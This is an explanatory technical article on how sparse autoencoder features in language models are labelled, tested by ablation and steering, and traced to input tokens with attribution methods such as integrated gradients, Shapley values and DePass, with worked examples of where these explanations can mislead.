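# How reliable are explanations that combine sparse autoencoder features with input attribution?

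## Background: features inside a language model and explanations that use them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items look like concepts a person could name, such as legal terms or expressions of praise. Input attribution methods score how much each piece of an input contributed to some quantity the network computed. Researchers combine the two to explain language models with statements of the form "these words activated this concept, and the concept produced this answer". Such an explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about what happened inside the model.

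### From text to activation vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of the transformer, the dominant design. The model looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, in a table. It then passes these vectors, one per token position, through a series of layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

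Each position carries one running vector through the layers, known as the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

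where $h_0$ is the embedding. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation vector. It has 512 entries in the small research model Pythia-70M and can have tens of thousands in a large model. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any single term contributed to it. A researcher can also add a vector to it, or subtract one, and let the remaining layers run on the altered version.

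The MLP treats each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. At position $i$, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel) computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

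In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this movement of information the fundamental action of attention heads. After a few layers, the activation vector at the word "good" may also contain information from a "not" several words earlier. The position where information appears inside the model therefore does not identify the token it came from.

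### Why single neurons were hard to read

Researchers looking for concepts in individual neurons, each of which is one number inside an MLP, found that many respond to several unrelated things. They call these neurons polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match a single clean property of the input.

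Their proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept looks like slight activity in many others. This interference does little harm when each concept is rarely present. To demonstrate the effect, they trained small networks to store five synthetic properties in two numbers. When the properties were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

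We don't yet know whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues list superposition as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are a poor unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

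### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at any one position, then it should be possible to find a dictionary of directions from which a short weighted sum rebuilds each activation vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this for two small models. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the two steps as

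$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and produces $f$, a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. A *feature* is a learned direction in the dictionary, given by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Its activation at each token position is its entry in $f$ for that position. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the features fail to reproduce. Training reduces the squared size of this error while keeping the number of active features small.

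The function $\sigma$ selects which features count as active, and three rules are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. It usually comes with a training penalty on the total activation, which has the side effect of shrinking activations that ought to be large. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. A value below the threshold becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged:

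$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Under TopK the number of active features is the same at every position, while under JumpReLU it can vary.

In a small invented example, the activation vector is $x = (2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.2)$ and the dictionary has four features with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$. The encoder uses these same directions, with no added constants. The dot products of $x$ with the four directions are 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.04, and the three rules give different results for these values.

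| Rule | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | (2.0, 0.9, 0.2) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0.9, 0) | 0.04 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0, 0) | 0.85 |

Using fewer active features shortens the explanation but increases the reconstruction error, which matters in real models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

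The dictionary an SAE learns is one of many possible ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE as a way to reveal "the" unique set of features. Barez and colleagues reserve the word *feature* for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal role in its expression. Training an SAE does not show that the directions it learns have either property.

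### What a feature label describes

A trained SAE produces directions identified only by number. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and use a second language model's summary of what those passages share as the label.

Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on further text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, scores ranged from 0.57, for a feature labelled as the number 5 with some response to names, down to −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object". A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was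 active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every instance of "stop" scored well.

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the rest of the computation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat each feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector goes back into the residual stream when it is. Top-activating passages give information only about the encoder vector.

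The text that activates a feature sometimes matches the output the feature promotes. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the logit of "s" the most, and "s" is the natural continuation in "let's" or a possessive. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature without this match. It is active mainly on sentences about financial and business competition, but amplifying it promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on the activating passages would mention business but not war.

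Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined how common such gaps are by comparing labels based on the text that activates a feature with labels based on the vocabulary tokens that the feature's direction favours. In a sample of 100 features from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, the two labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In the other 46, they described different aspects of one feature, or one label was a more abstract version of the other. The sample contained only labels that had already passed tests on both the input and the output side, so it probably overstates how well the two labels agree for features in general.

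Some features have effects that a list of words would not describe. Liu and Deng identified features whose decoder vectors alter how strongly the next layer's attention favours particular positions. Removing such a feature changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature of matched size at the same position. The median ratios between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 for features that affect where a position's attention goes, and from 9 to 37 for features that affect how much attention a position receives from later ones.

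### Ablation, steering and faithfulness

These removals are examples of ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero, or to its average, and measuring what changes. In the invented case above, with the JumpReLU rule, the second feature has activation 0.9 and direction $(0,1,0)$. Ablating it to zero subtracts $0.9 \times (0,1,0)$ from the activation vector and leaves $(2.0,\ 0,\ 0.2)$, which still includes the 0.2 that the SAE did not reproduce. If a researcher instead fed the model the reconstruction without that feature, the 0.2 would also be removed, and the measured change would mix the feature's effect with that of the reconstruction error.

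Ablation can distinguish between features that look equally active. For features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of tokens, Liu and Deng measured how much ablating each feature changed the logit of its most closely associated token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison features active at the same position, it was between 0.02 and 0.13.

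To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and observes what the model then produces. Adding three times the second direction to the example vector gives $(2.0,\ 3.9,\ 0.2)$. A common variant fixes the feature's activation at a chosen high value, which is equivalent to adding the multiple needed to reach it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered models this way on open-ended prompts such as "I think", and asked a judge model to pick which of three sets of generated text matched the feature's label.

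Ablation starts from the activation a particular input produced, so it gives evidence about whether the feature mattered for that input. Steering may push the activation far above anything the input produced, so it shows what a direction can do. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering differs between prompts and can be opposite to the one intended.

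Both test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the model's behaviour. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader. If a model classifies a film review as favourable, an explanation that attributes this to the word "superb" is plausible even before anyone has looked inside the model, because a person would explain the verdict the same way. A faithful explanation may convince no one if it involves a feature that nobody can name.

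Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use *faithfulness* more narrowly in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, to mean that an SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictive behaviour. They explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of individual features. An SAE can therefore do well by this standard even when an explanation built on its features is false.

### One explanation, three claims

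Suppose a user asks a model whether the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" is positive or negative, and the model answers "positive". An explanation tool highlights the token "superb" and reports that it activated a feature labelled "praise", which led to the answer. This is a typical format for an explanation, and it contains three claims: the label is right, the highlighted token caused the activation, and the activation caused the output.

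The label may be wrong. The feature might be active on any emphatic adjective, including "dreadful", or on the vocabulary of film reviews in general. Both causal links could still hold, but a reader would draw false conclusions about how the model will treat a hostile review. Finding the mistake requires checking the feature on text outside the passages used to produce the label.

The claim about the token can be wrong even if the feature's label is accurate. The feature is active at the position of "superb", but attention has already added information from earlier positions to the vector there. Part of the activation may come from "but", which signals that the second half of the sentence gives the verdict, or from the word "positive" in the user's question. Token-to-feature attribution is meant to measure each token's share of the activation, but its scores are estimates and can be wrong.

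The last claim can be false when the other two are true. The feature may correctly detect praise in response to the right word but have no effect on the answer, because the model reached "positive" through other features or through the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reproduce. Ablating the "praise" feature would then not change the probability of "positive". The label and the highlighted word would not show this, since both are based on what activates the feature.

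## Tracing a feature's activation back to the input tokens

To check whether the word "superb" activated the "praise" feature in the film review, a researcher needs a score for every token in the prompt. Researchers developed input attribution to explain a model's outputs, but it also works for any other number the model computes from its input, including a feature's activation at one token position. The researcher runs the model up to the layer where the SAE takes its input, reads off the feature's activation, and treats the whole computation as one function of the tokens. This function doesn't include later layers, so the scores don't show whether the feature affected the answer.

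In the formulas below, $e = (e_1, \dots, e_N)$ is the list of embeddings of the $N$ tokens, and $f(e)$ is the activation of one feature at one chosen position. The methods compare $e$ with a baseline $e'$, a list of embeddings that represents absent tokens. Each embedding in $e'$ might be a zero vector, the embedding of a padding token, or an average embedding.

### Four formulas

The simplest score comes from deleting one token and running the model again:

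$$D_i = f(e) - f(e_{-i})$$

Here $e_{-i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ replaced by its baseline. Replacement keeps the later tokens at their positions. Deleting the token would shift them all one position earlier, which may itself change the activation.

Deletion takes one extra run of the model per token. A gradient is cheaper, because a single backward pass gives the slope of $f$ with respect to every entry of every embedding. Multiplying each slope by the distance from the baseline gives *gradient times (input minus baseline)*, known as gradient times input when the baseline is zero:

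$$G_i = \sum_k (e_{i,k} - e'_{i,k})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,k}}$$

The sum runs over the hundreds or thousands of entries $k$ in one token's embedding, because individual entries mean little on their own. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so a token can score near zero even though the activation is sensitive to it.

For an active feature, the slope is the product of two parts. If $h$ is the activation vector at the chosen position and $w$ is the feature's encoder vector, then

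$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,k}} = w \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial e_{i,k}}$$

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models in clinical neuroscience, uses this product to pass scores from SAE features back to the input. It starts from many features, weighted by importance, so a token's score is for the whole mixture and readers can't tell from it which feature the token activated.

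A slope describes only what happens very close to the actual input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$I_i = \sum_k (e_{i,k} - e'_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,k}}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering models using attribution scores, averages the gradient over $m$ equally spaced values of $\alpha$.

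Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in $f$ at the moment it arrives:

$$S_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where $v(T)$ is the activation when only the tokens in $T$ are present. A prompt of 20 tokens has more than a million such subsets. In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call exact computation generally infeasible beyond that size, and researchers use a sample of random orders instead.

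Integrated gradients and Shapley values are *complete*, meaning that the scores of all tokens add up to $f(e) - f(e')$, the feature's activation on the input minus its activation at the baseline. Deletion scores and gradient times input need not add up to this difference.

### A feature for "not good"

Suppose a feature is active when a text negates a favourable word. Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $g$ do the same for "good", and let the activation be

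$$f = \max(0,\ 2ng - 0.5)$$

With both words present the activation is 1.5. If either is missing, the product $ng$ is zero and the feature is off. With both words absent as the baseline, the four methods give these scores:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

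Deleting either word removes the whole activation, so each scores 1.5 and the scores sum to 3, twice the actual activation. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone. Deletion does worse when words can substitute for each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either is enough to activate the "praise" feature fully, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

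The slope with respect to $n$ is $2g$, which is 2 when "good" is present. Extrapolating from this slope predicts that removing "not" would lower the activation by 2, although the activation is only 1.5. This linear approximation is accurate near the input but does not account for the point where the feature switches off.

Integrated gradients raises both values together from 0 to 1, so that $n = g = \alpha$. The feature stays off until $\alpha = 0.5$, and from there its slope with respect to each word's value is $2\alpha$. Integrating this slope from 0.5 to 1 gives each word 0.75. For the Shapley values, the word added earlier contributes nothing and the word added later contributes 1.5. Each word is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets 0.75.

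These figures assume an exact integral. With five equally spaced steps, the integrated-gradients score for each word is 0.96 instead of 0.75, and with fifty steps it is 0.76. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of connections between SAEs at different layers, approximated the integral with a sum of five terms, with zero as the baseline and a feature in the later SAE as the quantity to explain. Its scores were nearly identical across random samples of text, but this does not rule out an error in the integral, since too few steps would distort every sample in the same way.

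The inputs in *SCALAR* were features of an earlier SAE, not tokens. Arora and colleagues point out that integrated gradients was originally defined only for a model's inputs, and that researchers have extended it to internal units in several ways that don't necessarily preserve its guarantees. Tracing a feature back to token embeddings avoids this problem.

If the text contains "good" without "not", the feature is off, its gradient is zero, and all four methods give both words a score of zero. The scores don't show that adding "not" would switch the feature on. To find out why a feature stayed off, a researcher has to insert words and run the model again.

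Liu and Deng's alternative requires no prompt. They compare the embedding of every token in the vocabulary with the feature's encoder vector, reasoning that a token whose embedding points in that direction tends to activate the feature. The resulting list includes tokens absent from any particular text, which helps with features that are inactive on that text. But the method compares each token separately, so the list could include "good" and "not" without showing that the feature needs both.

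### Splitting the hidden states by source token

The gradient methods work backwards from the feature. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, work forwards. Their method, short for decomposed forward pass, keeps a running account of how much of every activation vector came from each input token. It writes the vector at position $i$ as a sum of parts, one for each source token $m$:

$$h_i = \sum_m h_{i,m}$$

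At the embedding layer, the vector at position $i$ is the embedding of token $i$, so the part for that token is the whole vector and every other part is zero. The parts then go through each layer as follows.

Before each block, the model rescales the vector by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. DePass takes this number from the original run and divides every part by it.

**Attention.** DePass also keeps the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from the original run. With the weights fixed, attention is a weighted sum, and each part can pass through separately:

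$$h_{i,m} \leftarrow h_{i,m} + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_{j,m} W_{OV}$$

The formula is for one head, and the contributions of all heads are added together.

**Neurons.** Each MLP neuron $k$ has an activation $z_k$ and adds $z_k v_k$ to the vector, where $v_k$ is the neuron's fixed output direction. DePass keeps $z_k$ from the original run and divides the neuron's output among the source tokens. To set the shares, it takes the dot product of each part with the neuron's input direction $u_k$ and applies a softmax:

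$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(u_k \cdot h_{i,m})}{\sum_{m'} \exp(u_k \cdot h_{i,m'})}, \qquad h_{i,m} \leftarrow h_{i,m} + \sum_k \alpha_{m,k}\, z_k\, v_k$$

At the SAE's layer, each token's contribution is the dot product of its part of $h_i$ with the feature's direction $w$. These contributions add up exactly to $w \cdot h_i$. The encoder adds a constant to this sum, and the SAE compares the result with its threshold.

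Hong and colleagues applied this to three features of SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using existing labels and one prompt per feature. For each position, they listed the tokens that contributed to the activation.

| Feature label | Position | Activation | Largest positive contribution | Contribution of the token at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climate change and its impacts | "climate" | 35.25 | "climate", 26.88 | 26.88 |
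| | "change" | 15.69 | "climate", 16.50 | 0.56 |
| | "environmental" | 7.47 | "climate", 9.44 | −0.66 |
| simplicity in various contexts | "yet" | 7.41 | "simple", 5.84 | 1.20 |
| | a comma | 3.53 | "simple", 1.70 | not listed |
| economic topics | "economic" | 15.06 | "economics", 5.94 | 4.91 |
| | "and" | 7.34 | "economics", 4.75 | not listed |

The climate feature was active at "environmental", which fits the feature's label well. DePass attributes that activation to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, and gives "environmental" a small negative contribution. If this attribution is right, a tool that highlighted the active position would point to the wrong word.

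These are seven activations from three prompts, and Hong and colleagues did not test them by removing "climate" and measuring the activation at "environmental" again. They also list only some of the source tokens. For the comma, the listed contributions add up to 1.36, but the activation is 3.53. One of those contributions, −1.89 from the marker that opens the text, is larger in magnitude than the contribution of "simple".

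### Why an exact sum does not make the split correct

Hong and colleagues present the exact sum as a strength of the method. It ensures that the whole vector is accounted for, but it does not determine which token each part belongs to. Any rule whose shares add up to one gives an exact sum, even if it assigns the shares at random.

The problem arises at the neurons. For example, a hypothetical neuron might receive 1.5 from one token and 0.5 from another, with an added constant of −1.5. Its activation is 0.5, and it would be zero if either token were missing. The softmax rule splits the 0.5 into 0.37 and 0.13. Integrated gradients gives 0.375 and 0.125, in proportion to the two inputs. Shapley values give 0.25 each, because the activation depends equally on both tokens being present. Each split adds up to the full activation. The neuron computes its activation from the total input without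 dividing it between the tokens, so the computation doesn't determine which split is correct.

The softmax rule also gives a share of a neuron's output to tokens that contribute nothing to it, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If one token contributes 2 to a neuron and 29 other tokens contribute 0, the first token gets 20% of the output and the other 29 share the remaining 80%. Larger contributions would make the shares less even, but the dilution grows with the length of the prompt. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rule heuristically, and kept it because it did better than two alternatives in tests that delete tokens from the prompt.

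Fixing the attention weights also leaves out a token's influence on where other positions attend. Suppose the word "but" makes a later position attend more strongly to "superb". DePass credits "superb" with all of the information that the later position receives from it, and gives "but" no credit for directing attention there. Gradient methods capture this influence, at least for small changes, because they differentiate through the attention weights.

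DePass therefore describes where a vector's contents came from in one run, under a chosen rule for the neurons. It does not show how the activation would change without a given token, because removing the token would change the attention weights and neuron activations that DePass holds fixed.

### Baseline, position and target

Scores also depend on the researcher's choice of baseline. In the "not good" example, both words were absent from the baseline, so the scores explain why the feature is active in this text when it would be off in an empty one. If the baseline instead contains "not" and lacks only "good", integrated gradients gives the full 1.5 to "good" and zero to "not". These scores explain what "good" added to a text that already contained "not". Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with the function $x_1 x_2$, where changing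 the baseline changes the scores from one half each to zero and one.

An empty text is hard to define for a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which predict the next token have no natural baseline, because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the embedding of its mask token is a natural baseline. This is a good reason to prefer the mask for such models, but the path from the mask to the input still passes through embeddings that the model never encountered in training. For example, the embedding halfway between the mask and "superb" belongs to no token.

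The DePass results show that attribution can depend heavily on which position is explained. Most of the climate feature's activation at "climate" came from that token itself, while almost none of its activation at "change" came from "change". A researcher could explain the activation at the position where it is highest, the activation at the last position before the answer, or the sum over all positions. Summing can hide that a feature was active at different positions for different reasons.

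A researcher can explain either the feature's activation or the value the encoder computes before it applies the threshold. The value before the threshold is more informative when the feature is off. With "good" alone, this value, $2ng - 0.5$, is −0.5 and its slope with respect to $n$ is 2, so the plain gradient shows that adding "not" would push the feature towards activating. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes this information because $n$ is zero.

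Whether we explain the activation or the value before the threshold also matters for active features in JumpReLU SAEs. Suppose the value before the threshold is $2ng$ and the threshold is 0.5. Along the path of integrated gradients, the activation jumps from 0 to 0.5. The gradients don't capture this jump, so the scores add up to 1.5 even though the activation is 2. Explaining the value before the threshold gives each word a score of 1, which adds up to the correct total.

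In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until a researcher has specified five things. Nguyen discusses scores for a model's outputs, but each of the five has a counterpart when the scores are for a feature's activation.

| Item in the contract | For an output token | For an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score | its logit, probability or log-probability | the activation, or the value before the threshold |
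| What is held fixed | for example, the text generated so far | the same, and any fixed attention weights or neuron activations |
| Target | a token or a span of text | which feature, at which position |
| Generation process | token by token, or by filling in masks | the same |
| Eligible inputs | the prompt, or also the generated text | the same |

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, gave to 120 factual questions. The text the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens of the chat format, much of it to the marker that opens the text. Treating these scores as an account of how the prompt led to the answer is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the generated text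 fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

The choice of score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same output token through its logit, its probability and its log-probability, and ranked the prompt tokens each time. The correlations between the three rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings. Nguyen did not test SAE features, so the size of the effect may differ for them. The fallacy can arise in the same way whenever a feature is active partway through a generated answer, because the model's inputs then include its own earlier words.

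The five items do not include the baseline or the path, which Nguyen treats as part of the computation. Sarpong and Commey include both in their list of choices that a researcher should report. In the film review, a researcher might explain the value of the "praise" feature before its threshold is applied, at the position of "superb", with nothing held fixed. The researcher would score the words of the question and the review but not the chat format, using an average embedding as the baseline for each word and a straight line as the path.

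### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

Even a fully specified score may not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which uses "feature" to mean an input, proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. In the worst case, someone who sees only the scores can do no better than random guessing when choosing between two statements about the model, such as whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the output.

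Attribution scores that satisfy completeness can be the same for two functions that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For example, the functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this change in output, so the single input gets a score of 1 in each case. But the slopes at the input are $+1$ and $-1$, so a small increase would raise the first function and lower the second. The plain gradient shows this difference, although it does not satisfy completeness.

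The theorem applies when the inputs can take many values, the baseline lies outside the region the question is about, and the set of possible models includes functions that bend freely between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily satisfy the last condition. The theorem rules out only a worst-case guarantee, so the scores may still be useful for many of the models people actually train. It concerns what a reader can infer from the scores of a method that meets its requirements, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

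These conditions don't cover questions about whether a word is present or absent, because the baseline is part of such a question. Complete scores can still mislead. For example, the functions $1.5ng$ and $0.75(n+g)$ both give "not" and "good" a Shapley value of 0.75 when the two words are present, but deleting either word lowers the first function by 1.5 and the second by 0.75. The Shapley values alone don't show whether the feature needs both words or responds to each independently.

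One reply to the theorem is that some methods do not meet its conditions in practice. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The router switches between MLPs along the path that integrated gradients follows, which makes the output jump. Nguyen found that the scores missed the total they should add up to by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices, the median error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Nguyen concludes that integrated gradients is not complete on this model, so the theorem does not apply to it. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the method's ranking still did better than random rankings on 91% of targets. This deletion result is the more useful part of the reply because it tests whether the scores are informative for a specific purpose,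 which falling outside the theorem does not establish.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive when combined with linearity and the rule that an irrelevant input scores zero. They show that, for smooth functions, any method with these properties equals gradient times (input minus baseline) plus a remainder that depends on how strongly the function curves. Such methods therefore give similar scores when a feature responds almost linearly to its input, but their scores can differ more when the response is nonlinear, as it is when a feature depends on a combination of words. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build scores up from very simple functions, so one must instead choose how to score those functions.

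Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative result. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be computing. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the function could be any differentiable one, because the gradient leaves the function's behaviour elsewhere open. It becomes informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature. Explanations can also become informative if they are known to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. They worked with tabular data. For a feature in a language model, the nearest equivalent to testing a neighbourhood would be to compute the scores on many similar prompts and check that they agree.

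*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated group. This result matters for explanations that are supposed to hold after retraining. For one trained model and one SAE, the relevant limit is instead the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

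Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the "praise" feature, that could mean replacing "superb" with "dreadful", "adequate" and "excellent", removing "but", and recording the activation each time. This takes more runs than computing a gradient and covers only the changes tested, but it directly measures how the activation responds to each one.

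## Measuring how much a feature affects the output

Token scores can show that "superb" activated the "praise" feature, but not that the feature led the model to answer "positive". Ablation tests this directly. Let $F$ be the output score to explain, such as the log-probability of "positive", and let $h_t$ be the activation vector at position $t$. Feature $j$ has activation $f_{j,t}$ at that position and direction $d_j$. Moving the activation to a baseline $b_j$, either zero or the feature's average, gives the feature's exact effect:

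$$E_{j,t} = F(h_t) - F\big(h_t - (f_{j,t} - b_j)\,d_j\big)$$

A positive value means that the feature raised the output score.

Each value of $E_{j,t}$ takes one extra forward pass. With a baseline of zero, a researcher can skip the inactive features, but a prompt of 150 tokens with 50 active features at each position would still need 7,500 passes. With an average baseline, inactive features need passes too, and a large SAE has millions of them.

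### Replacing ablation with a gradient

Researchers avoid these runs with a first-order Taylor approximation. For a small change $v$ to the activation vector,

$$F(h_t + v) \approx F(h_t) + g_t \cdot v$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to $h_t$. Ablation is the change $v = -(f_{j,t} - b_j)\,d_j$. Substituting it gives the first-order feature-to-output attribution:

$$E_{j,t} \approx A_{j,t} = (f_{j,t} - b_j)\,(g_t \cdot d_j)$$

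One forward pass gives every activation, and one backward pass gives $g_t$ at every position. The calculation for each feature then takes only a dot product and a multiplication. The formula is the same as gradient times (input minus baseline), with features in place of token embeddings. Interpretability researchers also call it attribution patching.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) checked the approximation on four model–SAE pairs, using versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit between the feature's activation and the output. The gradient is therefore a good guide to whether a feature helped or hindered an answer, although the size of the effect is harder to predict than its sign.

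### Where the approximation fails

The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant all the way from the feature's activation to the baseline. Suppose the probability of "positive" depends on the activation $f$ of the "praise" feature through an S-shaped curve:

$$p(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2f - 4)}}$$

Ablating the feature from an activation of 5 to zero lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.018, a change of 0.98. But the curve is almost flat at 5, with a slope of 0.0049, so the first-order estimate (activation times slope) is only 0.025. At an activation of 2, where the curve is steepest, the estimate is too large. It is 1.0, while the actual change is 0.48.

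The size of the error also depends on the output score. For the same feature at an activation of 5:

| Output score | Exact effect of ablation | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.025 |
| Log-probability | 4.02 | 0.025 |
| Log-odds | 10 | 10 |

The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise linearly with $f$, so the estimate is exact. When a model chooses between two answers, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits, which is a reason to explain that difference instead of a probability. Explaining the logit difference does not remove the problem, because a real model can also saturate in the layers before the logits.

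Integrated gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the actual activation, so it accounts for the curve much better. It estimates the change in probability as 0.96 with five steps and 0.97 with ten. Each step requires another forward and backward pass. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that integrated gradients also predicts an intervention's effect on the next layer's features better than the first-order term does, but requires more computation.

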